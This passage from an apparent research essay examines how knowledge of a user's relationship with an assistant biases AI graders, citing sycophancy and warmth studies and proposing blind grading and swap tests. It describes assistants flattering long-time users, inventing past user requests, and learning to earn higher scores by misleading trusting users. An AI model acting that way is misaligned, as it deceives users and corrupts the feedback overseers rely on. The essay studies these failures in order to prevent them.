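The memories caused many of the failures. When the researchers gave models memories from another case chosen at random, the rate of sycophancy failures in a smaller sample fell from 59–100 per cent to 6–42 per cent, depending on the model.

A user can also state the relationship directly. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* compares five models with versions trained to sound like a caring friend. The work has since appeared in *Nature*, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026). In the 2025 preprint, the warm versions answered factual questions wrongly 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. When users added a remark about their relationship with the assistant, the gap was 6.6 points, not significantly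 different from the gap without the remark.

Expressions of closeness had no significant effect on the gap, and expressions of admiration or deference narrowed it. Expressions of sadness widened it to 11.9 points, compared with 6.8 in the same analysis for questions with no added remark. One sentence about being close is a weak substitute for a year of conversations, so a longer relationship might still have an effect. But the experiment gives graders good reason to check the facts in a warm reply, especially when the user is sad.

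### When the grader knows the user

*PersistBench* includes a control that suggests how seeing a user's memories might mislead a grader. Five models answered the 200 sycophancy questions without the memories, but the grader still saw them. It marked about 30 per cent of the replies as sycophantic. Some of these replies may have been too agreeable, but Pulipaka and colleagues point out that the grader may also have seen agreement with the user's stored beliefs in replies from models that had no access to them.

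Suppose the memories record that the user thinks remote workers are lazy, and the user asks how to run a remote team. A model that hasn't seen the memories suggests a short meeting every morning. A grader who has read them may conclude that the model is pandering to the user's prejudice, although it would have given anyone the same advice.

In this example, the extra information makes the grader too harsh, whereas the worry is that knowing about a friendship will make a grader too lenient. The grader's instructions may influence which error occurs. The *PersistBench* grader was looking for sycophancy, and a grader looking for warmth might be too lenient instead. Rescoring the same replies with the memories hidden from the grader would show how much of the 30 per cent was due to the grader seeing them.

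In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) ran this kind of comparison with a different sort of context. A model answered a factual question, read what six named people supposedly thought, and answered again. Other models then graded the second answer from 1 to 5, once without seeing the six people's views and once with them. The graders scored the same answer both times, so any systematic change in the score had to come from them.

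The graders moved in opposite directions. On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B tended to raise its scores when the six people were right and lower them when they were wrong. Four others, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, did the reverse, while Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no pattern either way. Guerra and colleagues warn that averaging the graders can hide such disagreement. If one grader adds a point for a friendly relationship and another subtracts one, the average stays the same, but each would train an assistant differently.

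There is little direct evidence about how knowing the relationship affects a grader. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that a grader may misread replies because it knows the user, but their control doesn't measure how often this happens. Guerra and colleagues measure a shift in verdicts, but six strangers' views about a fact are a different kind of information from a year of friendship. Neither experiment tests whether a grader excuses flattery when told that the user and assistant are close. The risk is plausible, but a grader may also ignore the relationship and keep to its usual standard, as many graders did when Alloula and colleagues changed the definition of safety.

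### False claims about the relationship

A grader may also believe a user who claims a relationship that doesn't exist. If a user writes, "We agreed last month that you'd stop adding warnings," the developer may have a stored conversation that confirms or contradicts this. But if a user writes, "I'm Anna's husband. What time does she finish tonight?" the assistant's records probably can't show whether he is her husband.

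If a newcomer falsely tells the assistant, "You're always brutal about my stories," the newcomer is the one who gets the harsh criticism. If a man falsely claims to be Anna's husband, Anna could be in danger. A grader can therefore usually accept an unverified claim when it affects only how the assistant speaks to the person who made it, but should require better evidence when acting on the claim could harm someone else.

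The assistant can make false claims too. If a grader accepts claims like "As you asked me in March, I'll be blunt" without checking them, training could teach the assistant to invent such requests for every user. The grader should take the history from a stored record, not from the reply it is scoring.

### Which standards can stay fixed?

A developer could limit the damage by deciding in advance which standards the relationship may affect. One proposal is to keep the standards for truth and harm to third parties fixed, while letting manner and emphasis vary. The companion could then tell the user, "I can see why you'd dread a whole day near Mark, but it wasn't fair to make your sister choose." A stranger might leave out the first half. The companion may criticize more gently because of the friendship, but it still shouldn't tell the user that they did nothing wrong.

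A grader can apply part of this proposal by scoring a reply's truth before it learns about the relationship. It then receives the relational context and scores the reply's manner, but can no longer raise the truth score. Guerra and colleagues suggest a similar order, in which the grader first rates an answer blind and then reports whether the context changes the rating. They compare this with clinical trials, where the people assessing patients often don't know which treatment each patient received.

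Graders can still score truth inaccurately when the relationship is hidden. In the same study, graders relying on their own knowledge gave answers known to be correct a 4 or 5 only 73.3 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 97.5 per cent when they also saw the benchmark's correct answer. For the short story, graders could similarly be shown an experienced editor's list of faults, although editors can disagree about them.

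Emphasis is harder to separate from truth. A reply could spend four paragraphs praising the pupil's dialogue and then mention that the plot "could be a little tighter". Every sentence might be true, but the pupil would probably conclude that the story was ready to submit. So the standard for truth must cover the overall impression, and the relationship can affect emphasis only if that impression stays accurate.

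Harm to third parties also depends partly on the assistant's role. The fixed standard sets minimum duties, such as not lying to the piano buyer, and a role such as neutral marketplace assistant can add others.

A friend's request for silence is a harder test. Suppose a user tells a companion they have talked to for many months, "My novel goes to agents on Friday. Please don't say anything about it this week. I just want to enjoy having finished." On Wednesday, the user asks it to check the spelling in the covering letter. The assistant corrects the letter and doesn't mention that the novel's ending is weak. It has said nothing false and harmed nobody else, so the reply meets both fixed standards. The user may lose a chance with an agent because of the silence, but they are entitled to take that risk.

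If the user then asks, "It's good, isn't it?" the assistant can't truthfully answer "It's wonderful." It could reply, "You asked me not to talk about it until Friday. Do you want my opinion now?" A grader who didn't know about the request might mark this reply as evasive, but it is honest and lets the user choose whether to hear the opinion early.

The proposal fails in a more serious case. In January, a runner tells the same kind of companion, "I've been getting chest pains when I run. I'll see a doctor after the marathon, so don't bring it up again." In April, he asks for a plan for a 20-mile run. The assistant gives him a sensible plan without mentioning the pains. The plan is accurate and nobody else is at risk, so this reply also meets both standards.

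The runner's history supports opposite verdicts, because his request makes the silence look loyal while his symptoms make it dangerous. A good friend would probably say, "I know you asked me not to mention this, but please don't do a run like that until a doctor has checked your chest pains."

Adults are free to refuse medical advice, and a runner who keeps hearing the same warning may stop telling the assistant about his symptoms. These are good reasons not to repeat the warning when he asks for a pasta recipe, but much weaker reasons to stay silent when he wants help with the activity that brings on the pains.

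Serious danger to the user therefore has to be a fixed standard too, meaning one that applies in every relationship. Applying it may still require facts about the user. Nothing in the April exchange mentions chest pains, so a grader can't apply the standard without the history. A developer could give the grader that history in stages, disclosing the chest pains before it judges the danger, and the friendship and the request for silence only afterwards.

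### A swap test for graders

Researchers could give a grader the same exchange, word for word, with different accounts of the relationship, and check whether its verdict changes when it should, and only then. Pulipaka and colleagues instead varied the memories they gave to assistants.

| Exchange | Relationship A | Relationship B | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant bluntly names a story's real faults | A new user | A pupil who asked for bluntness | Yes |
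| The assistant calls the same faulty story ready to submit | A new user | A friend of many months | No |
| The assistant advises a seller not to mention a deadline | The seller's own assistant | A neutral marketplace assistant | Yes |
| The assistant invents a rival offer to raise the price | The seller's own assistant | A neutral marketplace assistant | No |

The last column gives plausible answers, but people who know these roles should decide. Writing coaches and their pupils could judge the first two pairs, and people who have bought, sold or mediated could judge the others. Neither sellers nor users who enjoy flattery should decide alone.

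The researchers could ask one group directly whether the verdict should differ between the two versions. That question may encourage people to look for a difference, so two other groups could each judge one version without seeing the other. If people disagree about a pair, the researchers should report the disagreement and leave that pair out of the score.

The grader should also judge each version several times, so that the researchers don't mistake random variation for a response to the relationship. When the verdict should change, it has to change in the right direction. The test also needs plenty of pairs where the verdict should stay the same. Pitis and colleagues' preference-reversal data can't show whether a grader overreacts, because the context always decides which reply is better in those pairs.

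Suppose people agree that the verdict should change in 60 pairs and stay the same in the other 40. A blind grader receives the same text for both versions, so it gets none of the 60 right and all of the other 40. An informed grader gets 42 of the 60 and 30 of the other 40 right. Its total is 72, compared with the blind grader's 40, but it makes ten errors that the blind grader avoids.

If all errors matter equally, 42 additional correct pairs outweigh ten new errors. The informed grader remains the better choice unless a new error does more than 4.2 times as much harm as an additional correct pair prevents. A new error could do that much harm, since wrongly approving the assistant's silence about chest pains could contribute to a death, while correcting a verdict on tone may only save a pupil some irritation.

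The result also depends on how often the relationship should matter. Let p be the share of pairs in which the verdict should change. The blind grader gets a share of 1 − p right, and the informed grader gets

0.70p + 0.75(1 − p).

The two graders are equally accurate when p is about 0.26. If only 10 per cent of pairs based on real conversations should change, the blind grader gets 90 per cent right and the informed grader 74.5 per cent. A developer therefore needs an estimate of p from real use, since the researchers chose the 60–40 split when they built the test. The estimate for the new errors would also be rough. Ten errors in 40 pairs is 25 per cent, but with so few pairs the true rate could plausibly be from about 14 to 40 per cent.

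The ten errors could do more harm in training if they share a pattern. The effects of unrelated errors may partly cancel out over many replies. But if eight of the ten involve calling a friend's faulty story ready to submit, the assistant can get higher scores by flattering users with long histories, and it would learn to mislead the people who have the most reason to trust it.

The developer should therefore read the ten exchanges before deciding whether to use the informed grader. If most of them involve false praise, the developer could have the grader score truthfulness before telling it about the friendship. That should remove many of the new errors while keeping most of the 42 correct changes, if those changes concern tone or whose side the assistant should take.
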